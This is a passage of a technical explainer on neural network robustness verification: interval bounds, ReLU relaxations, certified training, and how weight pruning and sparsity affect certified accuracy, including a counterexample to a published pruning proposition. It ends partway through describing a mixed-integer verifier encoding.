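# How weight sparsity and pruning affect the certified robustness of neural networks

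## Certified accuracy, unstable ReLUs and sparse weights

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change a neural network's classification. Testing a network against known attacks cannot show that it resists other attacks, so from about 2017 researchers began to build practical verifiers. These programs try to prove that no alteration below a stated size changes a given network's classification of a given image. Such a proof is called a certificate of robustness.

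Pruning makes a neural network smaller by setting many of its weights, the learned numbers it uses to compute its output, to zero. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero, so at 70% sparsity, 30% of the weights remain. Engineers prune mostly to save memory and computing time. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) showed that sparser networks can also be much faster to verify. A network that is faster to verify is not necessarily harder to fool, but certified accuracy, the usual headline figure, depends on both properties.

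### Robustness at one input and over a test set

A network is robust at an image x with correct class y if it predicts y for every image whose pixel values each lie within a chosen perturbation radius ε of the corresponding values in x. Researchers call this robustness in the L-infinity norm because ε limits the largest change in any single value. Two data sets recur in this field. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits with brightness between 0 and 1, and typical radii run from 0.1 to 0.4. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, and a radius of 2/255 means two of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel.

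A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin over the box of allowed images is positive.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. It adapts a toy problem from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

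- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)
- margin = 5 − a − b

At the input (0, 0) the margin is 5. With a radius of 2, each input ranges from −2 to 2. At least one of a and b is always zero, so the margin is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. Its lowest value is 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The network is therefore robust at (0, 0) for radius 2, and for every other radius below 2.5.

Nobody can read off the minimum like this for a network with thousands of ReLUs, so researchers use two partial methods, attacks and verifiers. An attack searches the box for an input that the network misclassifies. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back if it leaves the box. Finding a misclassified input proves that the network is not robust there, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. Gowal,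 Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an MNIST "eight" on which 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts found no error within radius 0.1, while exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network classified as a "two". A verifier tries to prove that the box contains no misclassified input. If it stops without a proof or a counterexample, the input is undecided.

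These methods give an upper and a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy over a test set. Attack accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack, is the upper bound, since a better attack might succeed on more inputs. Certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, is the lower bound. Xiao and colleagues call it provable adversarial accuracy and count only proofs found within a time limit, which is 120 seconds per image in most of their tests.

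Suppose a network misclassifies 250 of 1,000 test images, an attack fools it on another 150, and a verifier proves 450 robust. Attack accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy lies between them, and the 15-point gap is the share of images left undecided. If the verifier finds counterexamples that the attack missed, the upper limit falls too. The gap can close completely. For one MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust.

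Now suppose the network was already robust on 100 of the 150 undecided images, and some change to it lets the verifier finish on them while altering nothing else. Certified accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, but the network is no more robust than before. A rise in certified accuracy is therefore not, by itself, evidence that robustness has improved.

### Interval bounds and unstable ReLUs

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector c, let μ be the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths. The outgoing midpoints are Wμ + c and the outgoing half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on each endpoint of these intervals. Gowal and colleagues point out that IBP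 takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example with radius 2, both sums range over [−4, 4], and the ReLUs turn these intervals into [0, 4]. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, so the method cannot prove robustness, although the true minimum is 1. The bound is loose because it assumes a and b can both equal 4 at once, which no input within the radius achieves. For a general radius ε, the method gives a lower bound of 5 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 5 − 2ε. It therefore proves robustness only for radii below 1.25, half the true limit of 2.5. Setting the weight from b to the margin to zero raises the provable limit to 2.5 without changing the true limit at this input.

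Certification depends largely on whether a ReLU can switch between its two pieces inside the box. Let l and u be the computed bounds on its input. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged throughout the box, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stably active. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero, and they call it stably inactive. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. In the example, both ReLUs are unstable around (0, 0) at radius 2. Around (1.5, 1.5) at radius 0.5, the first sum lies in [2, 4] and the second in [−4, −2], so both are stable. The margin there is the linear function 5 − x₁ − x₂, and even plain intervals give its exact minimum of 1.

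Whether a ReLU counts as stable therefore depends on the input and radius, and in practice also on the method used to compute l and u, because loose bounds can make stable ReLUs look unstable. Xiao and colleagues found that, in the third layer of their MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by 128.5%, while a tighter version overestimated it by less than 36.8%.

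### The triangle relaxation

A stable ReLU is linear and costs a verifier almost nothing. For an unstable one, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the bent line of the ReLU by the smallest triangle that contains it. If s is the input of the ReLU and d its output, the triangle consists of all points that satisfy

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ s
- d ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

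All three constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software can minimise the margin subject to them. The minimum is a valid lower bound because the triangle includes every value the ReLU can take. The triangle also includes values the ReLU cannot take, and this slack grows as l and u move further from zero, because the triangle's area is |l|u/2.

With s = x₁ + x₂, the third constraint in the example gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so the margin is at least 1. The triangle succeeds where intervals failed because its constraints tie both a and b to s. The bound is exact in this small example, but in deeper networks some slack usually remains and builds up from layer to layer.

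Faster verifiers simplify the triangle further by keeping its upper edge and replacing the two lower constraints with one line, d ≥ αs, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) optimizes these slopes with gradient steps on GPUs to tighten the bound.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU considered as a function of its one input. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the resulting problems exactly, and the bounds were only slightly better than those of faster methods. The smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the verifier could prove. However, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this barrier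 with a significantly stronger relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time.

### Branching, and what a time limit does to it

The remaining slack disappears if the verifier considers the two cases of an unstable ReLU separately. In the example, if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then a = x₁ + x₂ and b = 0, so the margin is 5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1. The case x₁ + x₂ < 0 is symmetric, so the margin is positive in both cases and the proof is complete.

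Here one split fixes both neurons. In general, k unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, which is 1,024 for ten ReLUs and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general algorithm. The number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the total number. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

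Branch and bound, which Bunel and colleagues describe, is designed to check as few combinations as possible. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole box. If the bound is not positive, it splits one unstable ReLU, computes a new bound for each half, and discards every half whose bound is positive. It keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample. Tight relaxations shorten the search because they let the verifier discard branches early.

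Given unlimited time, such a program settles every input, so researchers call it a complete verifier. Some combinations of cases contradict each other and correspond to no input, and Xu and colleagues showed that a verifier may fail to finish the proof if its bounding method cannot detect the contradiction. They therefore solve a linear program where such a check is needed. An incomplete verifier, such as interval propagation without branching, computes one relaxed bound and leaves the input undecided if that bound is not positive, however long it runs.

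In practice every complete verifier has a time limit, so, as Tjeng and colleagues note, it behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries. Certified accuracy then depends on the time allowed per input and the hardware, as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues count an input as attackable if their solvers reach no answer in time. That is a safe convention, but it doesn't distinguish inputs that can be attacked from those that are robust but take too long to verify.

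### Training for robustness and training for proofs

Ordinary training lowers a loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the correct answers. Researchers usually judge the result by standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust training aims to lower the largest loss within the box around each training input. Finding that largest loss is as hard as verification, so practical methods estimate it from below or from above.

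Adversarial training estimates the worst loss in the box from below. At every step, an attack searches the box for an input with high loss, and the network trains on that input. The resulting networks often withstand strong attacks, but the procedure doesn't prove that they are robust or make a proof easy to find. Certified training instead uses the methods of an incomplete verifier to compute an upper bound on the worst loss, and trains the network to lower that bound.

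The IBP loss of Gowal and colleagues is the simplest case. Interval propagation supplies bounds on the final scores, and from these they build a pessimistic set of scores ẑ: the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for each of the others. With z for the scores on the unaltered input and ℓ for the usual cross-entropy loss, the network minimises

κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y).

They start training with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then lower κ to 1/2 and gradually raise ε to its target, because the intervals are at first too wide for stable training. Two-class cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^−margin), so in the example the loss is about 0.007 at (0, 0), about 0.31 at the true worst point, and about 3.05 for the interval bound of −3. Most of the training signal therefore comes from slack in the bound. Gradient steps can reduce the loss by raising the true margin or by narrowing the intervals.

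A certificate may therefore depend on how well the verifier suits the network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with the IBP loss. Interval bounds failed to certify 10.68% of the test images at radius 0.3. For the same network and radius, CROWN, a linear relaxation that is normally much tighter, failed on 65.26%.

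Zhang and colleagues' training method, CROWN-IBP, combines the two kinds of bound. A forward pass with intervals computes l and u for every hidden neuron. A backward pass then starts from the margin and replaces each unstable ReLU with one of its bounding lines (the lower line if the following weight is positive, the upper line if it is negative). It merges layer after layer until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the input. In the example, both following weights are −1, so the two upper lines apply and the bound is 1 instead of −3. The loss uses a weighted average of the interval bound and this tighter one, which is valid because both are lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues usually shift the average from the tighter bound to the interval bound during training, but they keep the tighter bound throughout for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

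*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which propagates intervals through only a small part of the box. An attack first finds a bad input. The method then places a smaller box of radius τ = λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1, shifts this box to lie inside the original one, and computes the IBP loss on it. In the example with λ = 0.1, if the attack finds (2, 2), the small box has its centre at (1.8, 1.8) and radius 0.2. Both ReLUs are stable on this box, and the interval bound is exactly 1. However, the loss no longer bounds the worst case over the full box, since inputs such as (−2, −2) lie outside the small one. SABR therefore gives no guarantee during training, and a verifier must check the finished network. The method becomes ordinary IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

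The best certified training methods are based on the loosest bounds. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to optimisation, because tighter relaxations produce losses that are harder to minimise. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe interval-based methods as the ones with the best results, although the networks do far worse on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones. A change of loss can therefore raise certified accuracy without any change in sparsity, so when a study prunes and retrains at the same time, a gain may come from the loss rather than the sparsity.

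### Ways of making weights zero

An L1 penalty adds the term λ₁ · Σ|w| to the training loss, where Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of all weights. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, regardless of the weight's size, so weights that contribute little to accuracy end up at or very near zero. A penalty on squared weights pulls more weakly as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights in place. The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, which pruning alone does not do.

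Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they matter least. The weights may be ranked across the whole network or within each layer separately, which *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) calls local pruning. Magnitude pruning works well with an L1 penalty. Xiao and colleagues train with the penalty and then set the remaining small weights to zero.

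Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or whole channels in a convolutional network, together with all weights that lead into and out of them. In the two-neuron example, deleting only the weight from x₂ to a would be unstructured, whereas deleting neuron b with its two incoming weights and one outgoing weight would be structured. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that unstructured pruning generally preserves accuracy better, but ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros, while structured pruning leaves a smaller network that runs faster.

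Pruning usually lowers accuracy, and further training recovers part of the loss. Fine-tuning continues training the remaining weights from the values they had at pruning. Rewinding resets them to their values before any training and trains the sparse network again. The choice affects comparisons with the dense, unpruned network. A fine-tuned network has had more training steps than the dense one, unless the dense one is also given extra steps. A rewound network starts from the same initial values as the dense one and trains for the same number of steps.

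Iterative magnitude pruning repeatedly trains a network, removes a fixed percentage of the smallest weights, and rewinds the remaining weights to their earlier values. If each round removes a fifth of the weights still present, five rounds leave 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for a sparsity of about 67%. The procedure comes from work on the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a dense network with random initial weights contains a sparse subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the dense network's test accuracy when trained alone from the same initial weights for at most as many steps. Li and colleagues extend the term to certified lottery tickets, sparse subnetworks that match the dense network in both standard and certified accuracy.

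## What the mathematics says about sparsity and bounds

A zero weight carries no uncertainty from one layer to the next, so it is easy to prove that pruning tightens a verifier's bounds within a single layer. However, pruning can fail to tighten them across a ReLU, and a proof published in 2026 does not account for this.

### Interval widths within one layer

Consider a single neuron before its ReLU. It receives values xⱼ, each from an interval with midpoint μⱼ and half-width rⱼ, and computes Σwⱼxⱼ + c. Each value can be written as xⱼ = μⱼ + tⱼ, where tⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The sum then splits in two:

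Σwⱼxⱼ + c = (Σwⱼμⱼ + c) + Σwⱼtⱼ

The part in brackets is constant. The other part has a maximum of Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ, reached when every tⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as wⱼ, and a minimum of −Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ. The outgoing interval therefore has midpoint Σwⱼμⱼ + c and half-width Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ. For a whole layer, these are the Wμ + c and |W|r of Gowal and colleagues.

Setting wⱼ to zero removes the nonnegative term |wⱼ|rⱼ from the half-width, so pruning cannot widen the neuron's interval if the incoming intervals stay fixed. Li and colleagues partly base their case for pruning on this rule, but claim only that the interval "tends to become smaller". Their caution is justified because pruning also moves the midpoint by −wⱼμⱼ, and the ReLU's output depends on the interval's position as well as its width.

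### Why the argument breaks at a ReLU

In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) state a stronger proposition, that pruning any set of weights from any ReLU network never widens an interval in any layer, before or after the ReLU, provided the remaining weights keep their values. They study networks that engineers use as fast stand-ins for slow simulations, such as a model of a chemical plant. A solver searches a fixed box of inputs for the best output, using the same interval bounds as a robustness verifier.

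The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It is correct that half-widths r become |W|r after a layer with weights W, and that a ReLU never widens an interval. The error is inferring that because the new interval is narrower, its lower bound is at least the old one and its upper bound is at most the old one. This doesn't follow, because a narrower interval need not lie inside the old one.

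One neuron is enough for a counterexample. Let

h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.6, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 1.2],

and prune the smaller of the two weights, −0.5.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of h | [−1.2, −0.1] | [−0.6, 0.4] |
| Width of that interval | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| State of the ReLU | stably inactive | unstable |
| Interval after the ReLU | [0, 0] | [0, 0.4] |

The interval before the ReLU becomes narrower, as the single-layer rule requires. But x₂ had kept the neuron below zero, and without it the neuron can switch on. The output width rises from 0 to 0.4, and a verifier now has one more ReLU to branch on. Any neuron in the next layer that depends only on h also gets a wider interval before its ReLU, so the proposition fails there too. Lastrucci and colleagues prove a second proposition, that the output interval becomes strictly narrower under extra conditions,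 but the proof relies on the first proposition and so has the same gap.

The claim does hold if the incoming interval of every pruned weight contains zero. The interval of each removed term wⱼxⱼ then also contains zero, so the new interval lies inside the old one. ReLUs preserve this nesting, so the argument carries through all layers. The interval after a ReLU contains zero unless the ReLU is stably active with a lower bound above zero. The weights that are risky to prune are therefore those that leave stably active neurons or, in the first layer, bright pixels.

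Another repair replaces the pruned term with its midpoint instead of zero. In the example, −0.5x₂ becomes the constant −0.55, and h lies in [−1.15, −0.15], inside its original interval. Lastrucci and colleagues do something similar when a neuron has lost all its incoming weights, adding its constant output to the biases of the next layer. The repair suits their setting because the input box never changes. But in robustness verification every test image has its own box, so one constant cannot match the term's midpoint in all of them.

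In the experiments of Lastrucci and colleagues, which cover more than 1,000 trained networks, average interval widths fell steadily as sparsity rose, even though the networks were retrained and fine-tuned and the proposition, as they note, does not apply to those steps. The effect was largest in deep networks, because each layer multiplies the widths it receives. In their largest deep and narrow network, with 20 hidden layers of 102 neurons, the average width was about 10¹⁰ before pruning, and the most effective method cut it by up to ten orders of magnitude.

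Their main test problem, however, has two inputs that each range from −3 to 3. This box contains zero and is probably large enough to leave most ReLUs unstable, which is when nesting holds. A box of radius 2/255 around a photograph is much smaller, so many ReLUs are stable on it, and pruning can make some of them unstable. The average interval width would not show this, because a few very wide intervals can dominate it.

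### The product −l·u

A measure of instability should account for both the width and the position of the interval. The area of the triangle relaxation is one such measure. For an unstable ReLU, the triangle has base −l and height u, so the product −l·u is twice its area.

Substituting l = μ − r and u = μ + r gives

−l·u = r² − μ².

The product −l·u is positive exactly when the half-width r exceeds the distance of the midpoint μ from zero, which is the condition for instability. Pruning lowers r, which reduces the product, but it can also bring μ closer to zero, which increases it. In the counterexample, r falls from 0.55 to 0.5 while μ moves from −0.65 to −0.1, so −l·u rises from −0.12 to 0.24.

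Li and colleagues use the product l·u to measure a neuron's stability, and both the RS loss of Xiao and colleagues and the later NRS loss build on it. Unlike a count of unstable ReLUs, the product distinguishes a ReLU with bounds −0.001 and 0.001 from one with bounds −10 and 10. Both are unstable, but relaxing the first adds almost no slack. But the product leaves out the neuron's outgoing weights, which determine how much of the slack reaches the margin.

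### L1 norms and L-infinity perturbations

A linear classifier has no ReLUs, so none of these complications arise and the worst case has an exact formula. Let w_y and w_k be the weight vectors of the correct class y and another class k, and let v = w_y − w_k. If every input value may change by at most ε, the attacker does most damage by moving each one by the full ε against the sign of its entry in v. The margin over class k then becomes

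worst-case margin = clean margin − ε‖v‖₁,

where the L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v. The clean margin is the margin on the unaltered input. The network is robust against class k up to the radius (clean margin)/‖v‖₁.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this calculation to explain why linear models are easy to fool. The loss of margin grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. If the weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image average 0.05 in absolute value, a perturbation of radius 0.1 can reduce the margin by up to 3.9. The paper's linear classifier for threes and sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack at radius 0.25.

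Interval arithmetic gives the same exact answer for a linear classifier if it bounds the difference between the two scores directly. If w_y = (3, 1) and w_k = (3, −1), the true loss of margin is 2ε, because the first input affects both scores equally. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting gives 8ε. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the subtraction before they compute bounds. An L1 penalty on the weights doesn't account for the shared effect and counts all 8 units of absolute weight. It still limits the loss of margin, since ‖w_y − w_k‖₁ can never exceed ‖w_y‖₁ + ‖w_k‖₁.

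The formula also suggests why adversarial training favours sparse weights. For two classes and a clean margin m, training on the worst-case input means minimising

ln(1 + e^(ε‖v‖₁ − m)).

The L1 norm appears inside the loss without anyone adding it as a penalty, and for any one training example it pushes all weights toward zero equally, as an L1 penalty does. An input feature keeps a non-zero weight only if its average association with the correct class, counting hard examples most, is at least ε. An attacker who can shift each feature by ε could cancel any weaker association, so putting weight on that feature would do more harm than good.

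Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ordinary L1 penalty pulls on the weights with constant force throughout training, whereas in adversarial training the pull from each example fades once its worst-case margin is large. That pull is ε/2 at a worst-case margin of 0 and less than 0.01ε at a margin of 5. With several classes, the ordinary penalty overestimates the damage more, because a single perturbation usually can't do maximal damage to every score at once. In deep networks it overestimates the damage even further. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

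Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out the connection for linear models that predict a number. If each input can change by up to ε, the worst-case squared error on one example is (|error| + ε‖β‖₁)², where β is the vector of coefficients. Minimizing this error resembles the Lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared error to obtain sparse coefficients. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients, many of them zero over part of the range of ε. The two solutions coincide exactly under conditions on the data and the size of β, and approximately for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero.

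The sparsity comes from the shape of the allowed perturbations. When Ribeiro and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, adversarial training behaved like ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients by penalising their squares but does not favour zeros. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) extends the analysis of L-infinity training to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

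Neither analysis covers deep ReLU networks, where the worst-case input changes with the weights and no closed formula exists. The tendency seems to hold there too, since Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training made their networks' weights sparser. But the effect was too weak to make the networks practical to verify without an L1 penalty and pruning.

### Small weights and zero weights

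The formulas so far depend on the absolute values of the weights, not on how many are zero. For example, if four inputs all have half-width ε, a neuron with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and one with weights (2, 0, 0, 0) both have intervals of half-width 2ε, although the first is dense and the second is 75% sparse. With weights (3, 0, 0, 0), the sparse neuron would have the wider interval. Halving every weight in a layer halves all its interval widths without creating any zeros.

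Magnitude pruning narrows intervals by a smaller percentage than the percentage of weights it removes, because it removes the smallest weights. If a neuron has ten weights with absolute values from 1 to 10 and equal incoming half-widths, pruning the smallest seven removes 70% of the weights but only 51% of the width. After training with an L1 penalty, the gap can be much larger. If seven of the ten weights have shrunk to 0.01 and the other three equal 1, pruning the seven small weights narrows the interval by only about 2%, because the penalty has already caused nearly all the narrowing.

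Exact zeros can also simplify the verification problem, depending on the verifier. Complete verifiers based on linear or mixed-integer programming pass the network to a solver as a list of constraints, and Xiao and colleagues note that sparser weight matrices leave fewer variables in those constraints. The weights must be exactly zero, because even a weight of 0.001 counts as an entry. If all the weights leading into a neuron are zero, its output is constant and the solver no longer has to consider two cases for its ReLU. If all the weights leading out are zero, the neuron can be deleted.

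Lastrucci and colleagues measured how much pruning shrinks the problem by counting the integer variables left after the solver's own simplifications. These variables represent the on-or-off choices that the solver may have to branch on. Pruning 80% of the individual weights removed only 13% to 32% of them, depending on the architecture, while pruning 80% of the neurons removed 78% to 80%. Pruning 99% of the weights removed 61% to 98%. Pruning individual weights removes few of these variables until sparsity is very high, because a neuron disappears only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections.

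Their solvers ran between ten and ten thousand times faster on the pruned networks. These networks had both a smaller problem to solve and narrower intervals, so the speed-up does not show how much each contributed. In a preliminary comparison, a penalty on squared weights before pruning was also tested against the L1 penalty, which favours exact zeros. The squared penalty gave at least as good a trade-off between accuracy and solving time for every architecture. With weight pruning and a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, the median increase in prediction error was 0.50% for the squared penalty and 8.39% for L1. These networks approximate a smooth function of two variables, so the ranking may not carry over to image classifiers.

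### Rescaling the weights

Narrow intervals are useful only if they are narrow relative to the margin. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the margin is 5 − a − b. Halving all the weights and dividing the constant 5 by four changes the margin to (5 − a − b)/4 for every input. This halves the sum of absolute weights and shrinks the interval on the margin to a quarter of its former width. At radius 2, the true minimum falls from 1 to 0.25 and the interval bound moves from −3 to −0.75. The signs are unchanged, and interval propagation still proves robustness only for radii below 1.25.

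Scaling the weights of a ReLU network by a positive constant, with the biases scaled to match, multiplies all the scores by one positive number, so neither the predictions nor the certificates change. In the linear case, the certified radius is (clean margin)/‖v‖₁, and scaling v changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. An L1 penalty therefore improves certification only if it leads training to weights that give more margin per unit of norm.

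*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) draws a related distinction for linear models. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, scales the loss, while adversarial training shifts the data relative to it. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, but subtracting ε‖v‖₁ makes it negative for correctly classified examples that an attacker could flip.

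The product −l·u also depends on scale. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so halving a neuron's bias and incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights does not change the network's function. For neuron a at radius 2, this rescaling shrinks the bounds from −4 and 4 to −2 and 2 and reduces −l·u from 16 to 4, but the ReLU remains unstable and the bound on the margin is still −3. A training term based on −l·u can therefore fall without the network becoming easier to verify.

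### Earlier theorems on sparsity and robustness

Before the work on pruning and certificates, two papers offered general theorems that sparse networks are more robust. Both concern the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which limits how much the margin can change per unit change in the input. If the constant is L and the clean margin is m, the prediction cannot change within a radius of m/L around the input. For a linear classifier under L-infinity perturbations, L is ‖v‖₁, where v is the weight vector of the margin, and this radius is exact.

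Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a linear classifier's accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size ε is at most tD/(2ε‖w‖₁), where t is the clean accuracy and D is the difference between the average scores of the two classes among correctly classified inputs. A smaller L1 norm of the weights raises this upper bound but does not guarantee higher accuracy. For attacks limited in Euclidean length, the corresponding formula uses the Euclidean norm of the weights, and sparsity brings no particular advantage. Consistent with this, pruned linear classifiers in their MNIST experiments resisted L-infinity attacks better, while the Euclidean distance needed to fool them stayed about the same or fell slightly.

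The theorem for deep networks assumes that pruning deletes each weight at random, independently of its value and of the other weights. Under that assumption, in a network without biases, an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant falls as the probability of deletion rises. Magnitude pruning violates the assumption because it chooses weights by their size. The theorem also leaves out the margin. If every weight is zero, the Lipschitz constant is zero, but the margin is also zero, so no prediction can be certified.

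The proof sketch also shows that the bound falls only by the probability that pruning switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer. If that layer has 100 neurons and each is off with an independent probability of 90%, they are all off with a probability of about 0.003%, so the bound hardly changes. At realistic widths, the theorem explains almost none of the gains that Guo and colleagues measured.

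On MNIST and CIFAR-10, moderately pruned networks withstood several attacks better than dense ones, but this advantage disappeared when sparsity became too high. One MNIST network with 99.07% sparsity had 67.9% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 78.9% for the dense version. All the networks had ordinary training, and their robustness was measured with attacks and estimates, so none of these results are certified.

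Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, dropped the random deletion and bounded the Lipschitz constant by a product of norms, one for each layer. For L-infinity perturbations, the norm of a hidden layer is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any of its neurons, and the last layer contributes ‖w_y − w_k‖₁. In the two-neuron example the norms are 2 and 2, so L is at most 4 and the guaranteed radius is 5/4 = 1.25, the same as with intervals. Pruning can never raise the norm of a hidden layer, which is a correct version of the intuition that zeros limit the spread of uncertainty. The counterexample does not apply here because the bound does not depend on whether any ReLU is on or off. For the same reason, the bound is usually very loose in deep networks. It also does not account for how pruning changes the margin.

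Wang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that weights closer to zero make a network more robust, which the bound supports as long as the margin is preserved. They then set the norm's exponent p to zero, so that the norm counts non-zero weights. But the theorem covers only p = 2 and p = ∞, and the number of non-zero weights does not limit the Lipschitz constant, since a single weight can be arbitrarily large. They also word the resulting conclusion backwards, writing that a higher share of non-zero weights makes the network more robust.

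Their experiments used adversarial training and PGD attacks at radius 8/255, and pruning had mixed results. Pruning 90% of the weights across the whole network and continuing adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 14.4% to 17.3% for a ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same treatment lowered accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 47.1% for a ResNet18 and from 44.3% to 36.9% for a DenseNet.

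Another of their experiments separates the effect of small weights from the effect of zeros more directly. They trained a sparse network, copied its weights into the full-size network, restored the missing weights at their initial values and continued training. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, attack accuracy was 44.7% for a dense network trained in the usual way, 45.2% for the 90% sparse network and 47.5% for the refilled one. The refilled network had no pruned weights, but its weights were closer to zero than those of the ordinary dense network.

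## Adding sparsity step by step to adversarial training

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who measured robustness only with attacks, Xiao and colleagues also tried to prove it. They started with an adversarially trained network that was almost impossible to verify, added four changes one by one, and ran the same complete verifier after each. Later methods have long surpassed the accuracies in this 2018 paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2019. But it reports certified accuracy together with an upper limit on robust accuracy and the share of inputs the verifier left undecided, so readers can see how much of each gain came from finishing more proofs.

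### The network and the verifier

The main network is small, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks of the same design and counted 4,804 ReLUs for MNIST and 6,244 for CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues trained the network on images altered by PGD, raising the attack radius from 0.01 to its target over the first half of training. They tested the finished networks with a 40-step PGD attack.

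For proofs they used the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which handles each image in two steps. The build step computes bounds l and u for every ReLU, first with interval arithmetic and then, where intervals leave a ReLU's state open, with slower linear programming. Every ReLU that is still unstable gets a binary variable q, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. With s for the ReLU's input and d for its output, the constraints are

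- d ≥ 0 and d ≥ s
- d ≤ u·q
- d ≤ s − l(1 − q)

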